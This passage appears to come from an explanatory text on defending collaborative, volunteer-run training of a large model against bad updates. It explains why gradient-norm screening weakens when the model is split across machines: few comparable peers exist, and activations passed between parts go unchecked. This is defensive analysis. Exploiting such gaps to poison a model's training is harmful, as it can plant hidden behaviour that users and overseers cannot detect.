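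Comparing norms is harder when no participant holds the whole model. In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, most contributors used consumer graphics cards, and the 8.6-billion-parameter model was too large for one machine. Each machine held one part of the network and exchanged intermediate results with the machines that held neighbouring parts. A server could compare gradient norms only among machines that held the same part, which leaves fewer honest updates to set the threshold. A norm screen on gradients would also not check the intermediate results that pass between parts.
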